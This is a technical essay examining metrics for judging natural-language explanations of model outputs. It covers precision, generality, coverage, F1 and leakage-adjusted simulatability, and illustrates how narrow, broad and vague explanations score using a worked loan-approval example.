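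Only figures in the same column are comparable, because each measure has its own scale. A cosine score of 29.6 means the average similarity between questions was about 0.70, which may be normal for questions on related subjects. Even within a column, the gap between the two tasks is hard to interpret. SHP items are much longer than StrategyQA questions, and long texts on different subjects share few word sequences. The SHP explanations may also apply more widely, but the table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to that rather than to the longer texts.

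Polyjuice is an older program that edits a given sentence without using the explanation. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes it as a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 with codes that select the type of edit. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types, including negating a sentence, changing a quantifier, swapping a word and deleting a phrase.

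Averaged over the three measures, GPT-3.5's questions were 68% more diverse than Polyjuice's. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage over a baseline that ignores the explanation. But Polyjuice is also a much weaker model, and it edits the original question instead of writing a new one, so most of its outputs will share words with one another. A fairer control would have been to ask GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for related questions without showing them the explanation.

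GPT-4 read the explanation and wrote questions to suit it, but its simulatable share was only 0.2 points higher than Polyjuice's. This suggests that reading the explanation helped less than one might expect. Small edits probably stay close enough to the original question for the explanation to remain relevant.

### What the formula leaves out

Generality doesn't depend directly on how many counterfactuals are simulatable. A set of two unrelated questions scores 1, and so does a set of ten. Covering more questions can lower the score. In the bird example, the penguin and ostrich questions alone have a generality of 0.75. Adding the sparrow question lowers it to 0.722, and it falls to 0.708 if the explanation also supports a prediction for "Can robins fly?"

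The Vendi Score would fix part of this. It gives two unrelated items a score of 2 and ten unrelated items a score of 10, although adding a duplicate can still lower the score. A simpler fix is to report each explanation's simulatable share next to its generality.

Generality is also undefined when fewer than two counterfactuals are simulatable, because there is no pair to compare. If each of ten counterfactuals independently had a 58.7% chance of being simulatable, which is the typical share, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would happen about 74% of the time. Researchers who drop undefined scores before averaging will therefore mostly drop the explanations that cover the least, which could make the full set look more general than it is.

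A larger problem is that the score depends partly on the generator. The explanations were the same in all four StrategyQA rows of the table, yet the Jaccard score ranged from 33.6 to 66.2. Mixing the questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raised diversity by about 12%. So two generality scores are comparable only if the counterfactuals came from the same generator and prompt.

The prompt for StrategyQA asks the generator for a follow-up question whose answer it "can confidently guess" from the explanation. It doesn't ask for questions that differ from one another, and several of its demonstrations stay close to the original. In one, the explained input is whether psychiatric patients can join the United States Air Force, and the follow-up asks about the Army. The explanation makes a claim about the whole military, so it would also support questions about submarine crews or military bands, but these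 count toward generality only if the generator writes them.

Asking for guessable questions also makes the sample depend on the explanation. Suppose a model explains that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar. The generator could write ten questions about lemons, limes and oranges there, and all ten would be simulatable. The share would be 100%, even though a reader would learn nothing from the explanation about most other plants. An explanation about every kind of tree could also score 100% on a different set of questions. The simulatable share mainly measures how often the generator managed to write a question that the simulator considered guessable. On StrategyQA, the generator failed to do this about 41% of the time.

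These weaknesses are another reason for caution about the near-zero correlation between precision and generality. Across the three similarity measures, the average rank correlation was between -0.007 and 0.017 on StrategyQA and between 0.007 and 0.048 on SHP. Chen and colleagues also report that the correlation was statistically significant on fewer than 3% of the examples, but this adds little because each example had only four explanations. Even if the two scores were unrelated, they would rank four explanations in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order 2 times in 24.

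### Coverage and the Anchors method

Coverage is the proportion of inputs from a stated distribution to which an explanation applies. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes coverage as how often people think they can predict the model, and precision as how accurate their predictions are in those cases. Chen's team uses similar measures but replaced coverage with diversity.

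Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, turned these ideas into a method for generating explanations. An anchor is an if-then rule about the input. For example, if a film review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always classify it as positive. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the explained input and $D$ a distribution of altered versions of $x$. For a rule $A$, let $A(z)$ be 1 if the input $z$ satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Then:

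$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right] \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\left[A(z)\right]$$

Precision is the proportion of altered inputs that get the same answer as $x$, among those that satisfy the rule. Coverage is the proportion of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule. The program alters film reviews by replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech.

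The program looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_{A} \; \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau) \geq 1 - \delta$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05. The precision requirement is probabilistic because the program can only estimate precision from samples. The program starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it draws more samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart and keeps the ten most precise. Adding a condition can never widen a rule, so the program discards candidates that cover less than the best valid rule found so far. It returns the valid rule with the widest coverage.

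Without the coverage criterion, this search could simply return a rule that lists every feature of the explained input. Such a rule always meets the precision threshold but applies to almost nothing else. Some real anchors are nearly this specific. For one person in a set of income records, the anchor used nine of the twelve recorded features, including age range, occupation and country, because nearly any change would have altered the prediction.

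Rules with similar precision can apply to very different shares of cases. In the experiments, anchors for a neural network had an average precision of 93.4% on data about former prisoners and 96.7% on data about loans. Their average coverage was 1.1% on the prisoner data and 16.6% on the loan data, about fifteen times as high.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested 26 students, who could answer "I don't know" when they weren't confident. On the income records, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43.1% of the test cases and were always right. Students who had seen one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that gives each feature a weight, made predictions for 89.2% of cases and were right 68.3% of the time. The LIME group thought the explanation applied far more widely than it did. This resembles the later test with simulators who can abstain, but the students' cases were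 a random sample from the dataset, chosen independently of the explanation.

To apply this to free text, a simulator has to do what a computer does for anchors, which is decide whether the explanation applies to a given input. The definition must also allow for predictions that differ from the original answer. An anchor always predicts the same answer again, whereas an explanation that Swan Lake lasts 45 minutes can support "no" to one question and "yes" to another. The notation for precision already handles both points:

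$$\text{coverage}(e_x) = P_{x' \sim D}\left(h_{e_x}(x') \neq \bot\right)$$

The simulatable share estimates this quantity when $D$ is whatever the generator writes. Researchers need to fix $D$ first if they want coverage figures that are comparable between two explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that realistic distributions are hard to design in some domains. For example, randomly replacing words in the Casablanca question would probably produce a lot of nonsense.

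### Error plotted against coverage

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer offers a way to show both quantities at once. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the relation between them the risk-coverage trade-off. The classifier gives each prediction a confidence score and withholds predictions that score below a threshold. Coverage is the proportion of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

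A simulator with an explanation works in much the same way. Suppose it predicts answers to ten questions and ranks its predictions by confidence. It gets the first four right, one of the next two wrong, and two of the last four wrong. Its error rate is 0 at 40% coverage, 17% at 60% and 30% at 100%. Another explanation might give an error rate of 10% at every level of coverage, which would be worse for a reader who predicts only when confident but better for one who has to predict every time.

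The simulators in the 2024 study only chose whether to predict, so each explanation gives a single point instead of a curve. That point's error rate is one minus precision, and its coverage is the simulatable share. To draw the rest of the curve, researchers would need to collect confidence ratings or use the proportion of simulators who make the same prediction. They would also need to specify an input distribution, because *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage and selective risk as averages over inputs drawn from one, and neither has a definite value without it.

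Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this area gives too much weight to confident errors and can get worse when the classifier or its ranking improves. The paper proposes dividing the number of errors by the total number of inputs, instead of by the number that received a prediction, and taking the area under the resulting curve.

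Their version of the error rate is useful even for a single point. For an explanation, it is the proportion of all questions on which the reader makes a wrong prediction, or (1 − precision) × coverage. Multiplying the StrategyQA averages gives a rough estimate that the reader would be wrong on about 12% of the generated questions, be right on about 47%, and make no prediction on the remaining 41%. A reader who always abstained would have an error rate of zero, so the rate has to be reported with coverage.

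### F-scores and explanations of neurons

An F-score combines precision with recall. Recall is the proportion of the relevant cases that an explanation captures. The usual version, F1, is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured precision and recall for free-text explanations. GPT-4 had written short descriptions of what activates individual neurons (small computing units) in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The paper treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all the strings that fit the description and on no others. Precision was the proportion of fitting strings that activated the neuron, and recall was the proportion of activating strings that fit the description.

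The team needed two kinds of test sentence for each description. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, and the team placed them in sentences. For recall, the team searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the description. They left out ambiguous cases. Across 300 descriptions, precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

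All 300 descriptions had scored at least 0.8 on an earlier measure, which correlated predicted with actual activations on ten pieces of text. Five contained the neuron's strongest activations and five were random. Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description could pass. If a neuron activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", the error would rarely show up in random text, which seldom contains "2001". In a test where half the strings contain "2001", precision drops to 0.5 for the same neuron and description.

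Counterfactuals written from an explanation resemble the sentences that Huang's team used to measure precision. Measuring recall would require questions found independently of the explanation. It would also require a definition of the relevant cases. For a neuron, these are the inputs that activate it, but the target model answers every question. For the BLT explanation, a researcher could count all questions about Casablanca to which the model answers that some food is hard to find, or could count every question in the distribution. With the second definition, recall would be the proportion of all questions for which the reader correctly predicts the model's answer, which equals precision multiplied by coverage.

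*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why precision is not enough on its own. An imaginary neuron activates on pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The F1 column below is calculated from the other two.

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
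| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The right description, "pet", has the highest F1, though it has the same precision as the narrower "dog" and "cat" and the same recall as the broader "animal". F1 still depends on which pictures are in the set. Adding six more wild animals would lower the F1 of "animal" from 0.67 to 0.40, below that of "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of scoring methods. One test deletes a random half of the cases to which a correct description applies, and a good score should fall. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests, including F1. Precision and generality would both fail the deletion test. If a simulator abstained on a random half of the questions it could have predicted, the rest would have the same expected precision and, if at least two were left, the same expected average similarity. Only the simulatable share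 would fall. Real narrow explanations lose the more distant cases first, and generality can detect that, but it can't detect when an explanation only makes the simulator abstain more often.

### Choosing the inputs

All these alternatives need a stated input distribution, and the choice can determine the result. The explanation "All birds can fly" covers almost none of StrategyQA, which has questions about pears, chopsticks and the Mariana Trench. It covers many questions about which animals can fly, and every question about whether a particular bird can. Each figure is correct for its own distribution. For a hiring model, the natural choice would be the applicants it is likely to receive, but a general question-answering model has no equally obvious choice.

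A fixed distribution also requires more inputs. If an explanation applies to 5% of the inputs, a researcher has to draw about 1,280 to get 64 predictions, compared with about 109 from a generator given the explanation.

One compromise would be to write a single pool of related questions for each explained input, without showing the writer any of the explanations, and then test every explanation of that input on the whole pool. The share of simulatable questions would then measure how much of the pool an explanation covers, and competing explanations could be compared on the same questions. Mayne and colleagues gain a similar advantage by using existing datasets, because the available heart patients are the same whatever the model writes about one of them.

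## How vague and overly specific explanations raise the scores

An explanation can score high on both precision and generality while telling its reader very little. A *narrow explanation*, such as "eagles have strong wings and can fly", supports predictions only for inputs nearly identical to the explained one. The target model usually responds to these near copies as it did to the original, so precision tends to be high. A *broad explanation*, such as "all birds can fly", makes a definite claim about many different inputs, which raises generality but creates more chances to be wrong. A *vague explanation*, such as "whether an animal can fly depends on its overall build", seems to apply widely but implies little or nothing about the target model's answers, so its scores depend almost entirely on how the simulator uses it.

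### A constructed example

Readers can check every score by hand in the following invented example. A lender's model approves a loan if the applicant earns at least 50,000 a year and has no past default. The applicant whose decision is being explained earns 60,000 and has no default, so the model approves the loan. Ten other applicants are the counterfactuals.

| Past default | Incomes | Model's decision |
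|---|---|---|
| no | 62k, 58k, 75k, 52k, 90k | approve |
| no | 40k, 30k | refuse |
| yes | 70k, 55k, 45k | refuse |

For generality, the similarity of two applicants depends on two fields, past default and income band (under 50k, 50k to 69k, or 70k and over). It is the share of these fields on which they match. The 62k and 58k applicants without defaults match on both, so their similarity is 1. The 62k applicant without a default and the 45k applicant with one match on neither, so their similarity is 0.

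Ten applicants make 45 pairs. Of these, 12 match on income band and 24 on default, for 36 matches out of a possible 90. The average similarity is therefore 0.4, so any explanation that supports a prediction about all ten applicants has a generality of 0.6.

| Explanation of the approval | Simulatable share | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: "about 60k, no default" | 20% | 100% | 0 |
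| Broad: "at least 50k, otherwise refused" | 100% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Vague: "overall profile", read strictly | 0% | undefined | undefined |
| Vague: "overall profile", simulator repeats the original answer | 100% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Complete: "at least 50k and no default, otherwise refused" | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Two cases: "62k without default approved, 45k with default refused" | 20% | 100% | 1.0 |

So far, the two scores work as intended. The narrow explanation covers only the 62k and 58k applicants without defaults. Its precision is perfect, but its generality of 0 shows that it is too narrow. The broad explanation leads to wrong predictions for the 70k and 55k applicants with defaults, which lowers its precision.

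The two-case explanation in the last row ties with the complete rule on precision and beats it on generality, although it covers two applicants and the complete rule covers ten. This happens because generality measures only how different the covered inputs are from one another, and the two applicants have nothing in common. Using both scores catches an explanation that makes one narrow claim, but not one that combines two narrow claims about very different inputs. A researcher who reported both scores would therefore rank the two-case explanation first.

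A vague explanation can still score higher than the complete rule, even if its writer doesn't know which applicants will be in the test. Writing the two-case explanation may require knowing that the test will include a 62k and a 45k applicant, but writing "About 60k without default approved, about 45k with default refused" does not. This looser version covers the 62k, 58k and 45k applicants, with a precision of 100% and a generality of 0.67.

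### When near copies differ in something that matters

A narrow explanation is precise only if the near copies don't differ in something that changes the model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medical advice. If someone writes that they sometimes have chest pain when they exercise, a model might suggest warming up and exercising less intensely. If the same person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The symptom in the explanation is still there, so a simulator would wrongly expect the original advice.

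Limpijankit and colleagues compared this medical task with summarizing news articles. They split each explanation into small pieces of information and counted a counterfactual as simulatable only if it contained every relevant piece. The news explanations used broad pieces, such as "key event and its timing", while the medical ones listed a particular patient's symptoms. The researchers expected the medical explanations to apply to fewer cases but thought they might be more precise.

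The medical explanations were less general than the news explanations, scoring 0.20 to 0.26 against 0.49 to 0.52. But they were also less precise, scoring 0.51 to 0.59 against 0.81 to 0.89. The caffeine example suggests one reason. Another is that GPT-4 Turbo, which split up the explanations, did so correctly for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones.

The prompts also account for some of the difference in generality. For news, the researchers asked the generator for articles with diverse content. For medicine, they asked for questions that contained the symptoms in the explanation, which more or less guarantees similar questions. They also encouraged broader news explanations by warning the target model that it would be "HEAVILY penalized if the explanation is too specific". An explanation's breadth may therefore depend as much on the instructions as on the model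 or the task.

### Broad claims without their exceptions

A broad explanation loses precision only if the counterfactuals include its exceptions. Without the three applicants who have defaults, the broad loan explanation would have a precision of 100% and a generality of 0.38. The complete rule would have the same scores, so readers could not tell from the scores that the broad explanation left out half of the model's rule.

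The counterfactuals used to test an explanation can miss its exceptions, as in a demonstration from the prompt that Chen and colleagues used to generate them. The question is whether the Palace of Westminster can tell time in the dark. The model answers "no" and explains that buildings cannot tell time. The follow-up question is whether the White House can tell time, but a building with a famous clock tower would have been a much harder test of that claim. The prompt calls for questions whose answers the generator can confidently guess, so it probably steers the generator away from exceptions in general, and an explanation such as "all birds can fly" is likely to be tested on more sparrows than penguins.

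Small differences in wording also change the scores. Suppose the broad loan explanation were just "approved because income is at least 50k", without "otherwise refused". Strictly, this entails nothing about lower incomes, though most people would still expect the model to refuse somebody on 30k. A strict simulator would abstain on the three applicants below 50k, and the scores would change from 80% and 0.6 to 71% and 0.52.

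Chen and colleagues use the strict reading. In another of their demonstrations, a model explains that gorillas do not fight pandas because herbivores do not fight other herbivores. The follow-up question is whether herbivores fight carnivores, and the correct response is to abstain. This is logically right, but it probably leaves out some of what ordinary readers infer from an explanation. When people hear a reason for a decision, they often assume the decision would have been different without it, and they will rely on that assumption even if the scoring rule doesn't allow it.

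### Vague explanations and the simulator's own guesses

A strict simulator cannot predict anything from the explanation "the applicant's overall profile", so both scores are undefined. A lenient simulator may treat the explanation as applying to everyone, since every applicant has a profile, but it then has to base its predictions on something other than the explanation.

In the table, the simulator repeats the original approval, which is right half the time only because the model approves half of the ten applicants. If the model approved eight of the ten, the same explanation would have a precision of 80%. A simulator that knew something about lending might guess that the model refuses people with low incomes or past defaults, and get all ten right. The vague explanation would then have the same scores as the complete rule, even though all the information came from the simulator.

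Something similar could happen on SHP, the task in which the target model picks the more helpful of two responses. In one of the demonstrations that Chen and colleagues gave the simulator, the target model prefers a response because it is "more holistic" and "more comprehensive". The follow-up post is from someone who is stressed and has gained weight. One response just tells them to go to the gym. The other sympathizes and offers advice on exercise, sleep and social support. The demonstration's answer is a confident guess that the model will pick this second, longer response.

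The explanation has some content, since it implies that the model prefers comprehensive responses. But "more specific", "more empathetic" or just "better" would have led to the same prediction, because the longer response is all of these. The same prompt includes a case that calls for abstaining, in which neither response offers more than one argument, but that doesn't help when one response is plainly better.

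Even the StrategyQA demonstrations don't strictly follow the entailment rule. In one, the model's explanation is that The Hague is in the Netherlands, which borders the North Sea. The simulator should predict "yes" when asked whether Amsterdam is near the North Sea. The explanation doesn't entail this, because a country can border a sea without all its cities being near it. The simulator presumably relies on knowing where Amsterdam is.

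*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gives direct evidence that model simulators will guess from very little information. The study asked GPT-3.5 whether it could infer GPT-4's answers to counterfactuals. When GPT-3.5 saw only the original question and answer, it guessed on 33% to 67% of the counterfactuals, depending on the format and which counterfactuals were used. Adding GPT-4's explanations raised this share by about 31 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the attempted questions by only about 2 points. These averages are rough because a few entries in the study's table impossibly list more correct guesses than total guesses.

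Guessing without an explanation can be reasonable when the counterfactual is nearly a paraphrase of the original question, because the original answer is enough to go on. And an explanation that allows many more predictions at the same accuracy may be very useful. But the same pattern would appear if explanations mainly made the judge more willing to guess. Similarly, when the 28 volunteers in that study saw explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. One volunteer reasoned that because an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would answer that police officers are in danger. The study gives this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

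A lenient simulator's fallback guess is hard to predict. The same study describes repeating the original answer as a common failure of model judges, but Mayne and colleagues found many errors in the other direction. Their five simulators saw two similar cases and had to predict whether the target model's answer would change. When it did not change, simulators given no explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. So a vague explanation could get quite different precision scores from two simulators that follow explanations equally well.

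Vagueness can raise scores even more when the output is a long text. For example, an explanation for news summarization might be that the summary should include the key event. Almost every news article has a key event, and almost every competent summary mentions it, so the explanation applies to nearly every article and is nearly always right. Even a strict simulator has no reason to abstain. The high news scores that Limpijankit and colleagues report therefore partly reflect how easy the claims were to satisfy. Other parts of their explanations, such as aggregated statistics or surprising details, are harder to satisfy.

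### Why the data showed no trade-off

Chen and colleagues found that the average correlations between precision and generality were all within 0.05 of zero, although one would expect the two scores to be negatively correlated if narrow explanations gain precision and broad ones risk losing it.

The study's design made a trade-off hard to detect. It calculated each correlation from four explanations of a single input, two by GPT-3.5 and two by GPT-4. The four were probably similar in breadth, because both models saw the same prompts and nearly all the demonstrations in the StrategyQA chain-of-thought prompt give a couple of facts and then a conclusion. For example, four explanations of why it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca would probably all mention pork and religion. Differences in their generality would then come mostly from which questions the generator happened to write.

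Noise in the precision scores makes a weak relation even harder to detect. With the reliability estimated earlier for StrategyQA, a true correlation of -0.1 would be measured as about -0.05, even if the generality scores had no noise. The study could not have distinguished a correlation that small from zero.

There may also be no overall trade-off between precision and generality, because explanations differ in quality as well as breadth. Somebody who understands a model well can describe it both more broadly and more accurately than somebody who understands it badly. This raises the correlation between precision and generality, while the temptation to overclaim lowers it. The news and medical results fit this, since the explanations with higher generality were also more precise, but the two sets of results differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

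A zero correlation between precision and generality doesn't rule out narrow or vague explanations. In the loan example, five of the six rows have defined scores, and the Spearman correlation between precision and generality across those five is exactly 0. Yet one of the five is narrow, one is vague, and one gets the best pair of scores by describing two applicants.

The lack of correlation between the two scores is a good reason to report both, but it isn't evidence that they are hard to exploit. It was measured on explanations that the models wrote without aiming at either score. Someone who wanted high scores would look for the rare explanations that do well on both for bad reasons, and a few of those would barely affect an average over hundreds of inputs. The danger is greater if developers train a model on the scores, because training can find such explanations without anyone intending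 it.

### What the possible repairs achieve

Strict entailment rules out all predictions from the vague loan explanation, but not those from the narrow explanation or the two-case one, because both entail their predictions. It is also hard to apply consistently, as the Amsterdam demonstration shows.

A stricter test of simulatability can create a new incentive, because the easiest way to make an explanation apply to more counterfactuals would be to leave things out. Under the rule in the news and medical study, a counterfactual is unsimulatable if it lacks even one piece of the explanation. Annotators found 52 of the 90 medical counterfactuals simulatable, and all but one of the other 38 contained between 40% and 79% of the pieces. If each piece independently had a 90% chance of appearing in a counterfactual, an explanation with one piece would apply to 90% of counterfactuals, and one with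 six pieces would apply to about 53%.

**Reporting the simulatable share** works well in the loan example. The share is 20% for the narrow and two-case explanations, compared with 100% for the complete rule. Multiplying the share by precision gives the proportion of all applicants predicted correctly, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports as overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is 100% for the complete rule, 80% for the broad explanation and 20% for the narrow and two-case ones.

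Adding a third score works because all the explanations are tested on the same ten applicants. Suppose instead that a generator wrote ten applicants to suit the looser two-case explanation, five earning about 60k without defaults and five earning about 45k with defaults. That explanation would then have a simulatable share and precision of 100% and a generality of 0.56. The complete rule's scores in the table are 100%, 100% and 0.6, so the third score would hardly help to distinguish the two explanations.

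The share doesn't help with lenient simulators either. If the simulator guesses about everyone, the vague loan explanation has a share of 100%, and its overall accuracy of 50% beats the narrow explanation's 20%. GPT-3.5 found a third to two thirds of counterfactuals "simulatable" before it had seen any explanation, so a high share isn't necessarily due to the explanation.

Requiring a minimum number of simulatable cases would stop a researcher from calculating generality on two inputs. A minimum of five would exclude both the narrow and the two-case loan explanations. But someone could meet that minimum by listing six applicants, one for each combination of income band and default, with the model's decision for each. Read strictly, this list would have a precision of 100% and a generality of 0.7, which again beats the complete rule. The list would be a better explanation than the two-case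 one, since a thoughtful reader might work out the rule from it, but it still shouldn't score higher than the rule itself.

Requiring a minimum number of counterfactuals per explanation also excludes honest explanations of decisions that depend on many details. In a larger test with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, Limpijankit and colleagues started with 50 explanations per task and five counterfactuals for each. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain-of-thought explanations of medical advice, only 24 explanations and 55 of the 250 counterfactuals remained in the results, so the average scores already leave out about half the explanations. The remaining explanations averaged about 2.3 counterfactuals each, so even a minimum of three would probably remove many of them.

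Researchers could reach the minimum by generating more counterfactuals, but this can change the scores. In a small test on 30 medical explanations, generating ten counterfactuals per explanation instead of three raised the number of simulatable ones from 41 to 95 but lowered their share from 46% to 32%. Generality rose from 0.187 to 0.227. On ten news explanations, generality rose from 0.497 to 0.595. Limpijankit and colleagues see no noticeable difference in these figures, which is reasonable for medicine. The increase for news is larger than the gap between chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations in their human evaluation, although ten explanations are too few to be confident about it.

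Fixing the set of counterfactuals before anyone sees the explanation seems the most useful repair, because it gives the simulatable share a stable meaning. It does not solve the problem with generality, since the loan example already uses a fixed set and the two-case explanation still gets 1.0. The researcher chooses how varied a fixed set is, so there is less reason to reward an explanation for covering inputs that happen to differ from one another, and the share of the set it covers is more informative.

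However, a researcher who cares about a particular kind of exception has to deliberately include more of those cases in the set. If only 2% of applicants earned over 50k and had a past default, a representative sample would give the broad loan explanation a precision of about 98%. The target model also mustn't know which cases are in the set, or its explanations could list them.

Mayne and colleagues come closest to this design by using existing records, and they ensure that each set has a mix of correct answers. This makes it harder to score well by always predicting the same answer, though it balances the correct answers rather than the target model's answers. Changing at most two features keeps the counterfactuals relevant, but it also prevents them from testing a broad claim about very different patients. Most free-text questions don't come from a table of records, so a language model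 has to write their counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues warn that such methods can produce irrelevant or incoherent ones. When they applied an earlier method to breast cancer records, some of the resulting patients were medically inconsistent.

They also do not let the simulator abstain. Hase and Bansal used this rule against very specific explanations. Suppose the simulator in the loan example must predict for all ten applicants, and repeats the original approval whenever the explanation doesn't help. The complete rule now scores 100%, the broad explanation 80%, the two-case one 60%, and the narrow and vague ones 50% each. This order is sensible, but a simulator given no explanation would also score 50% by approving everybody, so the score should be compared with what the simulator could have predicted without the explanation.

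## Scores that subtract what can be predicted without the explanation

A precision of 80% on yes-or-no questions doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because the simulator might have predicted many of the answers without it. If precision would have been 50% without the explanation, the explanation added 30 points. If it would have been 80%, the explanation added nothing, and if it would have been 90%, the explanation lowered it by 10 points.

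Simulators have two easy ways to do well without an explanation. They can repeat the original answer, which works whenever the counterfactual barely differs from the explained input. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, volunteers who had seen no explanation correctly predicted GPT-4's answers to 82% of the questions that only swapped a word such as "all" for a weaker or stronger one. Simulators can also use their own knowledge. Anyone who expects a language model to know basic facts will predict "yes" to "Can sparrows fly?", whatever the model has said about eagles. Chen and colleagues didn't test their simulators without explanations, so either shortcut could account for much of their StrategyQA precision of about 80%.

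The obvious remedy is to have the simulator predict first without the explanation and then with it, and subtract the first accuracy from the second. The result depends on what information the simulator has the first time, which questions it has to answer, and how well it guesses.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues used this kind of subtraction in 2020, with a further correction for explanations that give away the answer. Their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), takes five steps:

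1. The simulator predicts the target model's answer from the input alone.
2. It predicts again from the input and the explanation together.
3. It predicts a third time from the explanation alone. If this prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking.
4. Researchers sort the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups. Within each group, they subtract the accuracy in step 1 from the accuracy in step 2.
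5. They average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

In symbols, let $x_i$ be an input, $e_i$ the explanation and $y_i$ the target model's answer. Let $\mathbb{1}[y_i \mid \cdot]$ be 1 if the simulator predicts $y_i$ from whatever stands to the right of the bar, and 0 otherwise. The leakage indicator is $k_i = \mathbb{1}[y_i \mid e_i]$, and $n_k$ is the number of explanations in group $k$. Then:

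$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \left( \mathbb{1}[y_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbb{1}[y_i \mid x_i] \right) \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. In that group, the simulator gets 63 answers right from the input alone and all 90 with the explanation, a difference of 30 points. Among the ten that don't leak, it gets six right without the explanation and five with it, a difference of -10 points. Across all 100, the simulator's accuracy with explanations is 95% and the plain gain is 26 points, but LAS is only 10.

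Hase and colleagues used a small language model, T5-Base, as the simulator. They trained it on the target model's answers and randomly hid the input or the explanation during training, so that the same simulator could predict from the input alone, the explanation alone, or both.

The adjustment made a large difference. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the simulator reached 92.3% accuracy with one model's explanations, slightly more than the 90.1% it reached with human explanations of human answers. But the model's explanations had a LAS of -1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, another model's explanations led to 93.7% accuracy but a LAS of -15.8. This model's non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator, but the overall accuracy hid this because the simulator did well on the rest.

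Weighting the two groups equally keeps the larger one from dominating the score, but it also makes the score noisy. If 97% of explanations leak, as Hase and colleagues estimated for one collection of human explanations, the other 3% determine half the score, so each of them counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

The score for an individual explanation also depends on the simulator. Three of the researchers played the simulator on 600 items. The rank correlation between their results and T5's was 0.53 for leakage but only 0.29 for whether an explanation helped. Often an explanation led T5 to a wrong prediction but didn't mislead a person, or a person could predict the answer from the input alone when T5 could not.

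### Simulatability gain and its normalized form

Testing explanations on other inputs makes leakage much less of a problem, because an explanation normally gives away only the answer to its own question. Mayne and colleagues therefore correct only for what the simulator could have predicted anyway. Their simulator predicts once from the explained input, the target model's answer and the counterfactual, and once with the explanation added. The *simulatability gain* is the difference in accuracy:

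$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

A gain of 10 points means different things at different starting points. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the simulator's errors, whereas going from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of them. *Normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) divides the gain by the largest one that was possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

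An NSG of 1 means the simulator predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation does not change its accuracy, and a negative value means the explanation makes it less accurate.

The loan example shows how this differs from precision and generality. The simulator must again predict for all ten applicants. It falls back on the original approval, which is right 50% of the time.

| Explanation of the approval | Precision | Generality | Accuracy on all ten | NSG |
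|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Vague, simulator repeats the original answer | 50% | 0.6 | 50% | 0 |
| Two cases | 100% | 1.0 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Broad | 80% | 0.6 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Complete | 100% | 0.6 | 100% | 1 |

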